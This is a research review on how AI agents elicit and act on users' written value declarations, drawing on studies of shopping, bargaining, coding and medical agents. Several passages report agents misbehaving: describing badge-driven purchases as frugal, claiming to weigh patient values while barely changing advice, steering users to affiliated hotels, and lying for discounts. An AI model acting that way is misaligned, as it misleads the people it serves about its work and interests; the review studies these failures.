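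The older experiment, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), had a more encouraging result from much shorter conversations. Each of 388 people had five minutes to convey their preferences on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some people wrote a paragraph. Others answered GPT-4's questions, which were open-ended, yes-or-no, or about invented examples. GPT-4 then estimated how each person would answer new cases.

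For articles and stolen bread, GPT-4's predictions were significantly better after all three kinds of questioning than with no information about the person. Yes-or-no questions also did better than the self-written paragraph on all three subjects, although the difference for stolen bread could be due to chance. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less so. For email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu".

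Li and colleagues found no sign that answering the questions had shifted people's preferences, because people who had answered them and people who had written a paragraph gave similar answers to the new cases. Comparing the two groups would miss shifts in opposite directions that cancelled out.

The results most likely differ because one study's questions matched the tested decisions more closely. Li and colleagues asked about stealing bread and then tested people on stealing bread, while Su and colleagues asked about people's lives and then tested them on dilemmas. This explanation fits the medical finding that general statements predict particular choices poorly, but it remains an inference because the two studies also used different models, tasks and measures. Su and colleagues recommend short questions that force a trade-off of the kind the agent will face and ask what the person did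 in the past. Their own fixed questions, which included one about a forced compromise, partly followed this approach and did not help.

The closest comparison of questionnaires with interviews is a 2026 study by Deng and colleagues of how people rate products. According to Su and colleagues' summary, models based on adaptive AI interviews predicted the ratings no better than models based on a fixed questionnaire. Su and colleagues also cite work in which adaptive questions had an advantage only when few questions could be asked. Setup pages usually have this limit, because a user may answer five questions but not fifty.

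None of these studies compares all four methods on the same people's later choices, and there is least evidence for a text that an AI drafts and the principal approves. In Su and colleagues' study, an AI-written summary predicted no better than the answers it condensed. The principal could also approve a fluent draft that doesn't match what they would do, as Kressel and Chapman's students did with a sample living will. Users may also trust an agent too much because they helped to write its instructions. It is therefore safer for the AI to finish asking questions before it shows any draft.

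### PreCare, an assistant for care planning

In medicine, AI systems have begun to take on the questioning that doctors and social workers do. In *PreCare*, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) built a website for advance care planning in Taiwan after observing consultations at a hospital. A social worker there told them about a patient who had said nothing during a consultation and chosen every treatment. The family was shocked and kept asking questions afterwards. They learned that the patient wanted to die with dignity, and the patient changed the directive.

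PreCare has three AI assistants. One asks about values, one answers medical questions from doctor-checked material, and one goes through the consequences of each option, including cost and the burden on carers, before the user decides. The values assistant asks one question at a time. It scores each reply for relevance, appropriateness and content, and follows up when the score is low. Hsu and colleagues added the scoring because an early version responded politely to vague answers without pursuing them.

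Twelve people tried the website both with and without the assistants. They wrote an average of 358 words with the assistants and 88 without, and 11 of the 12 preferred having them. They also rated the assistants higher for exploring their values, the completeness of what they learned and confidence in their decisions. One participant had expected to accept all treatments but refused them all after learning from the website that resuscitation fails more often than it succeeds. Analyzing the person's values could not have provided this benefit, because the mistake was about medicine.

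But the study didn't test whether the resulting directives predicted anyone's later choices, and word counts are a poor substitute for that test. In Su and colleagues' interviews, longer transcripts contained relevant evidence for more of the dilemmas, yet the model predicted those people's choices no more accurately. Conversation also has drawbacks. One PreCare user felt pressed to reply quickly, with less time to think, and another lost confidence on realising how little they had understood. That loss of confidence may be a good outcome, since a person who is unsure can say so in the directive and leave the decision to a surrogate.

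### From "I value convenience" to a usable instruction

The following invented exchange applies these findings to an AI travel agent. The principal begins with "I value convenience." The AI asks about a recent trip that was less convenient than the principal wanted, instead of offering a draft. The principal describes a visit to their brother in Denver, when changing planes saved $60 but meant spending an afternoon in an airport. The AI asks whether convenience mainly means not having to change planes, rather than a better departure time or a closer airport, and the principal says it does.

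The AI then asks how much cheaper a one-stop flight would have to be for the principal to take it, and the principal says $75. It checks this with pairs of flights in which the one-stop always takes two hours longer. The principal picks the non-stop when the one-stop would save $80 or $100, but takes the one-stop when it would save $120 or $150, so the threshold is between $100 and $120. This is higher than $75, as the road safety experiment would suggest, because people give more weight to what matters most to them when they choose than when they name a figure. The AI uses $120 rather than $75 because the agent will be choosing flights.

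To find exceptions, the AI lists some headings (who is travelling, who is paying, who is waiting at the other end) and warns that most people forget at least one. The principal realises that they had been imagining every trip alone. With their four-year-old daughter, they would still take the non-stop if it cost $200 more, or $300 more, but at $400 they aren't sure. Only now does the AI write a draft:

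"When I travel without my daughter, book the non-stop unless a one-stop saves at least $120 and adds no more than two hours. When she is with me, book the non-stop if it costs up to $300 more. If the difference is bigger, ask me. I prefer morning flights."

The AI shows which answer each sentence is based on. The last sentence is based only on the flight to Denver leaving at nine, which was just the cheapest time to go, so the principal deletes the sentence.

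## How AI agents act on values they are given

A principal's written preference for non-stop flights has no effect until an agent reads it and books a ticket. Even if the text describes the principal well, the agent can misread a value, or mention it and then do something else. Researchers have begun to test whether agents act on written values, usually by giving them values the researchers chose. Such tests can show whether the text changed what the agent did, but not whether a real person would have made the same choice.

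### Shopping with one value in mind

In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four web agents, AI systems that operate a browser by clicking and typing. The 14 tasks ran on copies of real sites such as Amazon and Google Flights, and included buying milk, booking a flight and renting a car. In some runs, the agent received only the task. In others, the prompt added that the user held one of six broad values, such as tradition or universalism (concern for all people and for nature), or one of six concrete preferences, such as vegan food or cost savings. The agent reached the final page in 427 runs.

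The added sentence often changed the result. Agents chose organic milk for a user who valued universalism and looked for family-owned cafés for one who valued tradition. When given broad values, agents mostly used what Gebreegziabher and colleagues call interpretive reasoning, in which the agent works out what the value might mean on the current page and then looks for signs of it. They mostly used procedural reasoning for concrete preferences, going straight to a search term or a filter. For example, when the user wanted to save money, GPT-4o searched for "discount headphones", filtered by price and picked a pair.

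The procedural runs were shorter but took less account of competing considerations. The interpretive runs compared more options but left the agent more room to choose a poor proxy for the value. For example, agents treated a durable brand as evidence of universalism. In some runs about tradition, they planned to look for long-established cafés, then filtered for more than four stars and took the first result. A principal could prevent this by writing, "I value tradition, so pick a family-run café over a chain even if its rating is lower."

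The study can't show whether the agents made the right trade-offs, because the researchers decided what counted as acting on each value. For flights, universalism meant choosing a shorter flight with lower emissions. An agent would have passed whether it paid $130 or $1,300 to avoid 80 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Each prompt also contained only one value, so the study didn't test declarations with conflicting values, such as "I care about the environment and I am careful with money."

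When the prompt stated no value, the agents tended towards frugality and conformity. They bought cheap items and treated star ratings and best-seller badges as reasons to stop looking. On average, the headphones they bought were at the 9th percentile of price, the milk at the 28th and the shoes at the 42nd. These averages come from very few purchases, because the 55 runs were spread across four agents and 14 tasks, so each agent did each task about once.

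If agents do tend to save money by default, writing "I am careful with money" often won't change what they do. A user who would pay extra for headphones that last has more reason to write that preference down.

### When a shop's badges compete with the declaration

In six of the tasks, the copied sites displayed badges for discounts, best sellers and popular choices. The agents searched much less when they saw these badges. With a value in the prompt, GPT-4o averaged 5.86 steps (rounds of reasoning and action) without badges and 2.6 with them. The averages for DeepSeek and Claude also fell by more than 40%, while OpenAI's Operator showed a smaller drop that was not statistically significant. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the drop, because buying a product took fewer steps than renting a car, but the drop remained after adjusting for task type.

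In their shorter searches, the agents sometimes missed the right product. For a user who valued frugality, they consistently bought the first headphones with a discount badge, even when comparable ones without a badge cost less, and then described the purchase as frugal.

Runs that matched the user's value were 1.77 steps longer on average than runs that went against it, so it is tempting to tell agents to look at more options. The link is weaker than Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggest. They report an effect size (η²) of 0.13, which would mean that step counts and alignment share 13% of their variation. Their own test statistic, F(2, 424) = 6.53, implies about 3%:

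η² = (2 × 6.53) / (2 × 6.53 + 424) ≈ 0.03

Longer searches may also be a by-product of tasks in which the value was easier to act on.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all four of these agents, but researchers still treat the page's influence as a problem. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the user's task with a row of x's and let the agents continue. They generally acted more often when the page already suggested a next step, such as buying a product whose options were all selected, than when a choice was still open. An agent can therefore move towards a purchase with no information about what the user wants, so a completed booking is poor evidence that the agent used the declaration.

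*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) puts a monetary value on sentences that sellers can add to a listing, such as a "best-seller" claim. Suppose the claim makes an agent as likely to recommend a kettle at $52 as it would be at $45 without the claim. The claim is worth $7 to the seller, and a principal who is careful with money could lose $7 on every such purchase. Measuring the effect in dollars would let a tester see whether a written value declaration reduces it.

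*CAVEAT* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use websites, keeps the user's decision the same and changes what the site stands to gain. If the agent then chooses worse, the likely cause is the site's incentives and not an unclear request. A company could do something similar by running each test booking twice, once with the badges hidden. If the agent buys something different, the badges influenced its choice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggest hiding such badges from agents in ordinary use. This might be more reliable than writing "ignore discounts" in a declaration, though they did not test it.

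### Acknowledging a value and acting on it

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how much a patient's stated values changed the treatment AI models recommended. In 104 trials, four models each read a cancer case and a heart disease case 13 times, once with no stated preference and 12 times with a sentence such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". The models scored from 1 to 5 how aggressive their own recommendations were, and Basu measured how far each score moved from the one given with no preference.

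| Model | Score with no preference | Average shift in points | Average shift as a share of the scale | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 62.5% |

In every trial that included the patient's values, the models reported taking them into account. Basu concludes that this reassurance can hide recommendations that barely changed, and describes the shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum. But the shifts are 13% to 27% on the study's own index. Dividing by the scale's four-point range twice gives the smaller figures.

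Even the larger numbers may understate how responsive the models were. A model that starts at 2 can move three points up for a patient who wants more treatment, but only one point down for a patient who wants less. Whatever the starting score, the largest possible shift towards what patients want, averaged over patients with opposite wishes, is two points, or 0.5 on the index.

Basu also did not establish how far the scores should have moved. One of the two patients had chest discomfort, which a doctor would probably want to investigate whatever the patient thought about natural remedies. The scores that moved in the wrong direction are more worrying, because a patient who asks for caution should not get a more aggressive plan. But the study can't reliably rank the models, because it had only two cases, one run of each, and scores that the models gave themselves.

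GPT-5.2's starting score was 1.5 points higher than Claude's or Gemini's, a bigger gap than the average shift that a patient's statement produced in any of the models. If that pattern holds more widely, changing the model could affect a recommendation more than adding a declaration, and a principal who switches models would need to test the declaration again.

Basu also tried six ways of improving GPT-5.2's response to one case, but none made a statistically significant difference. When the model had to list the patient's values before reasoning, its average shift fell slightly, from 0.167 to 0.146. Two other methods did better. One had the model score each treatment against several criteria, and the other had it state its own default leaning. Each raised the share of shifts in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%, or from four of eight to five.

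### Whether more detail or more reasoning helps

Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that a model's advice matched a user's values better when the model was given two relevant values than when it was given all 19. They compared the order of the user's values with the order in which the advice expressed them, using a correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.13 with no information about the user, 0.29 with all 19 values and 0.37 with the two relevant ones. Giving the model the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity together left it at 0.13. Training a small add-on for each value, and using it with the selected values, raised the correlation to 0.52.

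The prompt with selected values also named relevant values that the user cared little about, and removing these made the advice match users less well. A user could include such values in a declaration with a line such as "I don't care about airline status or free drinks." An agent could use that line to decide what to give up when two values conflict.

Human readers noticed much less difference. When 51 people rated how strongly the advice expressed the selected values, the average rose only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. The correlations came from an AI rater that mostly scored advice from a small model, although the methods ranked in the same order with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The advice was the poorest match for users who cared most about power, status or achievement, perhaps because developers train models to be cautious and considerate. A principal may therefore need a more explicit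 declaration to get an agent to push for a promotion than to have it choose a charity.

Asking a model to reason more about values can also make it represent people less accurately. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, had models simulate real users of Yelp, Foursquare and Reddit from records of their past behaviour. The more the models were told to reason about psychology and values, the more extreme and alike the simulated people became. Their values varied 7% more than those of the real users without the added reasoning, and 41% less with the most reasoning.

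Prediction accuracy rose from 36% to 42% for people's Yelp star ratings but fell from 38% to 31% for the sentiment of their Reddit comments. An agent that reflects at length on "I care about the environment" could similarly treat its principal as a stereotypical environmentalist who always takes the train and never minds the cost.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to have one model propose several actions and a second model, trained on what real people did, choose among them. Most of the improvement on star ratings came from training the first model on real behaviour, which raised its accuracy from 22% to 43%. Adding the second model raised accuracy to 47%. The study didn't use written declarations, but it gives a principal some reason to include a few past choices, and what they paid, alongside the values they think explain those choices.

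### Instructions for agents that bargain

Researchers chose the values in most of these experiments, but in studies of bargaining, people write the instructions themselves. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write prompts for agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota, as both buyer and seller. Without a deal, the seller could trade in the car for $18,000, and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000. Participants earned more when their agents captured more of the $4,000 difference, and they could rehearse as often as they liked before submitting a prompt.

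*Agentic Interactions* reports that outcomes varied at least as much when AI agents bargained for people as when people bargained for themselves, even though everyone had the same goal. The participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, and a numerical summary of their prompts' wording explained 63%. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to write instructions that make an agent pursue one's goal. This matters for value declarations because some participants failed to get what they wanted even though they knew exactly what it was.

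The participants also saw examples of good and bad prompts. According to notes from a talk on *Agentic Interactions*, the bad ones set strict price limits, while the good ones described a strategy and overall goals. These examples were part of the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that strict limits lead to worse deals. Even if they do in bargaining, a threshold in a declaration could still work for a booking agent, which can simply compare a posted fare with it. A bargaining agent has to decide what to offer next, and it can't work that out from a maximum price alone.

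A larger contest also suggests that wording matters. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which people designed and refined prompts for negotiating agents. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the competition involved 286 prompt writers and 182,812 negotiations, and showed that the strategy in the prompt was a central driver of outcomes.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reached a nearly opposite conclusion with real goods. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. Their agents then traded for a week without consulting them and made 186 deals. Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which some people's agents used a much smaller model. On average, the larger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market with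 a median price of $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

The two findings are compatible. Anthropic compared the effect of one feature of the instructions, aggressiveness, with that of a large difference between models, while Imas and colleagues' participants could rewrite the whole prompt and see how it performed. One part of the instructions also seemed to affect prices in Anthropic's market. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, almost all of it because they had given higher asking prices in their interviews. Telling an agent to negotiate hard apparently added little beyond the asking price, which gave it something definite to act on.

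The agents could follow style instructions that were easy to recognise. One employee asked for an agent that acted like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it stayed in character through sales of a plush dog and a painted pumpkin. Another employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. It had judged his taste well but evidently didn't know he had one. A shopping declaration should therefore list what the principal already has, which people may leave out because it doesn't feel like a value.

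The employees with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at an average of 4.06 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.05 among employees with the stronger model.

Success is easier to measure in bargaining studies than it is for value declarations, since almost everyone wants a better price. But one employee told Claude that being thought of as nice by colleagues mattered more than haggling, so an extra $3 might have been a failure for that employee.

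### How well agents follow long instruction files

The instruction files that programmers write for coding agents can run to hundreds of lines, while a settings field holds a few paragraphs. The agents' later work also leaves a record that researchers can check. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, extracted 14,902 instructions from real files and looked for evidence that agents had followed them when changing the same software. They could check only 2,053, partly because many were vague and others, such as running a linter (a program that checks code for errors), leave no trace in the finished files.

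On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the changes to which it applied, but they followed most instructions either always or never. They followed 54.4% of instructions every time, 37.3% never and 8.3% some of the time. Some of this split was inevitable, because an instruction that applied to only one change had to fall into one of the first two groups. But even among instructions that applied to at least five changes, agents followed 86% either always or never.

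The exact percentages are uncertain because software did the checking, and only 71% of the 94 checks that Voria and colleagues inspected by hand tested the instruction correctly. Some errors made the agents look more obedient than they were, and others less. Still, the split is a good reason to test a declaration line by line. A principal who sees the agent respect the spending limit has learned little about whether it will remember the preference for family-run cafés.

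The length of an agent's configuration file may matter less than programmers think. For *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 coding sessions with Claude. The file contained an instruction to start every function, a self-contained piece of code, with a particular comment. Without the file, the agent never wrote the comment. With it, compliance was 60% when the file had 25 lines, 65% with 100, 68% with 250 and 64% with 500. Moving the instruction from the top to the bottom made no detectable difference, and neither did adding a second file with an instruction not to put such comments inside functions.

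This result casts some doubt on Anthropic's advice to stay under 200 lines, but it covers only one simple instruction. The extra lines described the project and contained no conflicting values. The contradictory instruction was also more general than the one it opposed, so the result doesn't show what happens when two equally specific instructions conflict.

The task made a much bigger difference. Compliance was 84% when the agent built a button and 45% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on. Each further function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average, though the decline was uneven and much of it came within the first few functions. If an agent started at 80% compliance and declined steadily at that rate, it would reach about 69% after ten more functions. Someone who gives a shopping agent a list of 30 groceries might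 want to check the last few items as well as the first.

The newest model McMillan tested, Claude Opus 4.7, complied about 82% of the time when it wrote code, compared with 68% for the main model under the same conditions. It also ran on a newer version of Claude Code that gave it more time to think, which may explain part of the difference. In a quarter of its trials, it asked a question instead of writing code. No one could answer during the test, but asking may be the better response when the principal is available.

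Agents can also go wrong by obeying instructions that are out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) explains that programmers often write descriptions as commands. "Use print() for progress messages" may only describe how the code worked when someone wrote the line. Claude Code presents the whole instruction file to the model with the words "you MUST follow them exactly as written", so the model is still told to follow the command after the code has changed. A travel declaration could contain a similar line, such as "Book the hotel by the station", left over from a trip when the principal had a broken ankle.

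Voria and colleagues also cite an experiment in which agents solved more software problems with files written by developers and fewer with files written by AI. The differences were small and the tasks had nothing to do with personal values, but the result is another reason for principals to edit an AI's draft before they approve it.

### Checking a plan before the agent acts

If an agent can't be relied on to apply every line of a value declaration, a second AI system could check its plan. Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, built a prototype that does this. Users choose ready-made sets of rules, such as a vegan lifestyle or Jewish dietary law, and set how strictly each applies on a scale from 1 to 5. Before the agent acts, the checker compares its plan with those rules and with a minimum ethical standard that applies to everyone.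 It can then block the plan, revise it or ask the user.

Watson and colleagues used benchmarks to test whether the checker stopped agents from complying with harmful requests. It reduced one model's harm score by up to 98.3%, but the benchmarks didn't measure whether a vegan user would have been happy with the restaurant the checker approved.

A checker seems most promising for absolute rules such as "never buy leather", because it can compare the rule with a product description and stop the purchase. It might also catch an agent about to buy the first discounted headphones without comparing prices. But it reads the same declaration as the agent, so it can't fill a gap in the text. If both systems interpret "careful with money" as the lowest fare, the checker will approve a cheaper one-stop flight even if the principal would have paid more for a non-stop.

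## How strictly the agent should follow the text, and what it does when the text is silent

Suppose a declaration includes the sentence "I fly non-stop", and the only non-stop flight to Denver leaves at 5 a.m. An agent that treats the sentence as an order books that flight, while one that treats it as advice might choose a one-stop flight at 9 a.m. Both agents understand the sentence, but they assume different amounts of leeway.

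### How much leeway people want to give

Patients differ a great deal in how much freedom they would give others to override their advance directives. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, Sehgal, Galbraith and colleagues (1992) asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway a surrogate and doctor should have to override that choice if doing so seemed best for the patient. Of the patients, 39% would give no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway. Seven in ten chose one of the two extremes, and no single level of leeway would have suited most patients.

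Older outpatients were less strict. Hawkins, Ditto and colleagues (2005), in *Micromanaging Death*, questioned 337 patients aged 65 and over and their surrogates. Only 9% thought a surrogate should have no leeway, and many favoured a lot or complete leeway. Among patients who wanted a directive, half preferred one that stated only general values or goals, such as a dignified death. Fewer wanted to add treatment instructions, and fewer still wanted treatment instructions alone.

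Familiarity with the treatment may explain part of the gap between 39% and 9%. The dialysis patients were deciding about a treatment they already had several times a week, while most of the outpatients were probably imagining treatments they had never had. This is only a guess, because the studies also differed in their wording and in the patients' health. If it is right, a principal might want an agent to follow a weekly grocery list exactly but use its judgement when planning a first trip to Japan.

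People seem willing to give leeway even after they have thought about it. In *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, some participants attended a session where they learned about and debated letting surrogates enrol patients in research. A month later, 71% of them would give their own surrogate leeway even over a high-risk gene transfer study, a larger share than in a control group. For a vaccine study, the session's effect didn't last the month.

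All of these patients gave leeway to people, usually people they knew. An AI agent given leeway would mostly apply its developer's defaults, so the popularity of leeway in medicine is weak evidence that people would want to give it to software.

Even surrogates who know the patient often misjudge how the patient wants decisions made. In a study by Hawkins and colleagues, patients on average wanted surrogates to have more leeway than the surrogates thought they should have. This is a good reason for a written declaration to state how much leeway the agent has.

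### Marking which sentences bind

English law has a simple way to separate binding instructions from preferences. In a lasting power of attorney, a person appoints someone, called an attorney, to make decisions about their money or health. The official form has one box for instructions, which the attorney must follow, and another for preferences, which the attorney should bear in mind but may depart from. According to the form, most people leave both boxes blank and talk to their attorneys instead. An unlawful or unworkable instruction can delay the whole document until a court removes it.

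A value declaration could use the same two headings:

"You must ask me before you spend over $600 on a flight, and you must never give a seller my home address. I prefer non-stop flights and seats near the front. Drop a preference if following it would cost me more than $150 or make me lose most of a night's sleep."

With this text, the agent could skip the 5 a.m. nonstop flight and book the one-stop at nine. The last sentence matters most because it specifies when the agent should set a preference aside.

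Sudore and Fried (2010), in *Redefining the "Planning" in Advance Care Planning*, suggest questions doctors can ask to establish how much leeway a patient gives their surrogate. One is whether the surrogate may work with the doctors to make the best decision they can, even if it differs from what the patient said earlier. Another is whether there are decisions the surrogate should never change. The answers would show which of the patient's wishes are preferences and which are instructions. Sudore and Fried want patients to have this conversation partly for the surrogate's sake, since relatives report guilt when, for example, they cannot provide the care needed to honor a patient's wish to die at home.

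A sentence under "must" binds the agent even in cases the principal never imagined, which is a reason not to put everything there. In one of Sudore and Fried's examples, a patient with lung cancer has decided against a ventilator, then develops acute heart failure that a short time on one could treat. Someone who followed the refusal strictly might let the patient die of a treatable problem. Similarly, an agent told "must fly non-stop" could leave a principal stranded if their father has just gone into hospital and the day's last non-stop flight is full.

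Making an instruction binding doesn't help if the reader decides that it doesn't apply. *Translation of patients’ advance directives in intensive care units* describes a study of 477 patients who died in intensive care at a German university hospital, 13% of whom had advance directives. Clinicians judged that half of these directives didn't fit the patient's condition, but a later review of the records found that 89% did. The reviewers, unlike the clinicians, knew that every patient had died.

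### Signed limits on what an agent may buy

An agent may ignore a "must" that is only written in a text file. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) builds some limits into the payment itself. Payment systems have been built on the assumption that a person clicks "buy" on a website they trust. According to AP2's documentation, when an agent pays instead, the shop can't be sure that the customer authorised the purchase, and it is unclear who is accountable for a mistake. AP2 addresses this with a mandate, a digital record with a cryptographic signature that makes any alteration detectable.

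When the user is present, they approve the exact purchase. Otherwise, the agent may buy something that meets constraints the user has already approved. PayPal gives budget, product categories and timing as examples. In both cases, a code computed from the order's details ties the payment to one checkout, so the agent can't use the same approval for a different basket.

Before going to bed, for example, a principal could sign an authorization for one return ticket to Denver from 3 to 6 June for at most $400. If the fare falls to $380 at two in the morning, the agent can buy the ticket without waking the principal. If the agent tries to spend $450, the purchase doesn't match the authorization, and the payment can be refused whatever the agent has concluded about the principal's values.

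A mandate only works for limits that a computer can compare with an order, such as "at most $400" but not "careful with money". The agent can also choose badly within those limits. A $395 ticket with a nine-hour wait in Phoenix would satisfy every constraint in the example, and the signature might make it harder for the principal to dispute the charge. A mandate therefore serves the same purpose as the "must" lines, but the agent still needs the rest of the declaration to choose among the tickets it allows.

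### A duty of loyalty

Leeway also gives the company behind the agent room to favour its own interests. If a principal writes "somewhere comfortable near the centre", fifty hotels may qualify, and the company may earn a commission from three of them. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a more expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews. A principal whose agent did this would probably never find out.

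They propose a legal duty of loyalty, similar to the duty that lawyers owe their clients. It would fall on the companies that develop and deploy agents, because software has no legal personality and no assets with which to pay damages. The companies would have to:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions;
- keep the agent from steering users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the user's interests;
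- use the data that the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Genasci Smith and colleagues don't think disclosure is enough, since users seldom see the options an agent rejected. They also doubt that American courts would impose the duty without new legislation, because existing agency law requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. They would start with health care and finance, where professionals already owe such duties. Private lawsuits would probably not enforce the duty well, because each user loses only a little and rarely notices.

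The closest thing to a federal law is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which was still a discussion draft in August 2026. It would prohibit agents from benefiting their providers "to the detriment of the user" and require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission. The law is also unsettled in medicine. *The Roboagents Are Coming!* considers patients who appoint a chatbot as their health care agent and calls for clarity about its legal status.

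A duty of loyalty would make it safer to give an agent leeway because it addresses conflicts of interest, but it would not prevent misunderstandings. For example, an agent that earns no commission can still misjudge what its principal means by "comfortable".

### Vague goals and dishonesty

Sometimes the principal benefits from vagueness. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Among those who delegated the reporting to a machine, about 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules for what it should report, but only 12% to 16% were when they set a goal on a scale from maximising accuracy to maximising profit.

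A likely explanation is that setting a goal lets people profit from a lie without explicitly asking for one. The scale may have encouraged this by presenting profit as a legitimate choice, so the result doesn't show that every vague instruction leads to cheating. Choosing profit on the scale is closer to telling an agent "get me the lowest price, however you do it" than "I am careful with money". An agent could follow the first instruction by falsely telling a museum that its principal is a student.

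In further experiments with language models, the most effective safeguard was a user prompt that explicitly banned cheating on the specific task. General reminders about ethics were less effective. A principal who gives an agent a lot of leeway over prices could therefore add, "Don't say anything false about me to get a discount."

### Ask, search or predict

Even if a principal carefully separates preferences from instructions, the declaration will not cover every decision. Suppose an agent finds an overnight flight that costs $160 less than the daytime one, and the declaration doesn't cover overnight flights. The table shows three ways the agent could proceed.

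| Response | What the agent does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Sends the principal both flights and waits | Takes the principal's time, and the fare may rise |
| Retrieve | Finds a message the principal sent after an earlier night flight: "Never again, I was useless for two days" | The remark may be old, or a joke |
| Predict | Estimates from past bookings and similar travellers that the principal would refuse | The reason for the estimate may be impossible to check |

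Medical ethics ranks these kinds of evidence. Funer and Hempeler (2026) explain in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that a surrogate should first follow what the patient expressly decided in advance. If there is no such decision, the surrogate should infer one from the patient's values and past choices. If that is impossible, the surrogate should choose what a reasonable person would want.

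Express decisions come first partly because they are better evidence of what someone would prefer. Funer and Hempeler also draw on the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who argue that a directive is an act of will as well as evidence. By signing it, the patient makes a decision. The message about the night flight was a complaint to a friend, not an instruction, so an agent should treat it only as evidence, even though the words are the principal's own and sound more definite than most declarations.

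Sudore and Fried's wider argument supports asking. They think it is a mistake to try to make treatment decisions in advance, because people predict their own wishes badly and can't foresee the circumstances. They say planning should instead prepare patients and surrogates to make the best decision when the time comes, treating a directive as only one consideration. They base this on existing research and leave it to later studies to test whether such preparation improves decisions.

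It suits a principal who can answer messages even better than it suits a patient, and it suggests that the declaration could include instructions for how to ask questions as well as answers to them, such as "If you need to ask me about a flight, show me two options at most, with the total price and the time I'd get home." Sudore and Fried recommend asking patients which outcomes they most hope for and fear. A traveller who most fears missing the start of a meeting could write that down, so the agent would know which fact to put first.

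### The dispute over preference predictors

Doctors can't ask an unconscious patient what they want, so medical ethicists have argued mostly about how to predict it. Earlier proposals would have predicted a patient's wishes from traits such as age, sex and religion. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed using the patient's own words. Developers would fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of text that could include the patient's emails, blog posts, health records and answers to medical questionnaires, ideally with permission given in advance.

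The model would predict which treatment the patient would choose, how sure they would be and how much they would want their family involved. Developers could give health records more influence than shopping history by training the model on the health records for more rounds. The main benefit would be for people who differ from others of their age and background, because a predictor based on group averages gets them wrong. Earp and colleagues argued that the model would need to be only somewhat better than human surrogates, whose accuracy they described as close to chance. That bar is too low, because the 2006 review found that surrogates were 68% accurate.

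Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that such a predictor (a "P4") fails whether or not the patient has left relevant evidence. If the evidence exists, the family and doctors would do better to read it themselves, because fine-tuning removes information about when the patient said something, to whom and how seriously. If it doesn't exist, the model will still produce an answer based on patterns in its general training, and the family may think that answer reflects the patient.

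Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. For most of her life she belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support in such cases, and she often repeated this view to her family. Recently she told a close friend that she was having doubts, but she hid them from her family for fear of being judged. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to repeat the older view because it appears more often in her messages. Nobody has tested this. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* argues that the balance between different kinds of training data depends on technical choices.

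As an alternative, Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever. It would search the patient's messages by meaning instead of exact wording, then show the relevant ones word for word, with their dates and sources, under headings for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would weigh them. If the search found nothing relevant, they could see that.

Retrieval can compromise privacy. While searching for Alice's views on life support, the retriever might reveal an affair, or something a friend told her in confidence. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first. The problem is smaller when a personal agent shows principals their own messages, but it still arises when the agent explains a choice to someone else, such as a friend sharing the booking.

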